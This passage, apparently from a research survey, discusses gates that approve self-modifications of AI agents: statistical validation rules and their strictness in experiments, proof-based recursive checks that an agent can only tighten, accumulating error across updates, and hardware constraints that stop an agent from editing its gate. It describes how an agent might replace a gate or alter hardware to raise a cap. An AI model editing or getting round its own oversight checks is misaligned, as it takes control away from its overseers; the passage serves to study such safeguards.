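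This rule eventually stops approving anything. If the agent fails only 4 per cent of its tasks, fixing all of them could add at most 0.04, which is less than the worst-case loss of 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case. It can approve further improvements, but it needs more test runs as the remaining gains shrink.

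They also tested how strict such checks are in practice. A language model proposed 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science problems in Python, and two passed their validation procedure. In later, more thorough tests, between 26 and 39 per cent of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model had generated them. One proposal that these tests confirmed as an improvement had failed validation because the 48 validation tasks did not provide enough evidence for it.

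Recursive checks would let the agent improve the gate without waiting for people. Such checks are straightforward for a limit that the agent can only tighten. If every gate accepts only a replacement with the same or a lower cap, a cap that starts at 50 can never exceed 50, however many times the agent replaces the gate. Proving this does not require the agent to trust its successors' reasoning in general, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. But such a gate could never raise the cap, even if the agent later had far more data and could safely use a higher one. An agent that could raise the cap whenever it proved this to be safe would have to trust the proofs of its later selves, so it would face the obstacle.

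Testing each update avoids the need for proof, but the risk of error accumulates. Cai and colleagues guarantee progress over a series of updates only if the error probabilities of all the updates sum to no more than a set limit. To keep that sum below 5 per cent over 100 updates, the average error probability per update must be below 0.05 per cent.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed hardware-level constraints among the possible ways to protect a gate. One example would be the provably compliant hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Such a constraint stops the agent from editing the gate's code, but an altered processor could still accept a cap of 5,000 where the code allows at most 50. Designers could add a second chip to check the first, but they would then have to keep the agent from altering that chip too.
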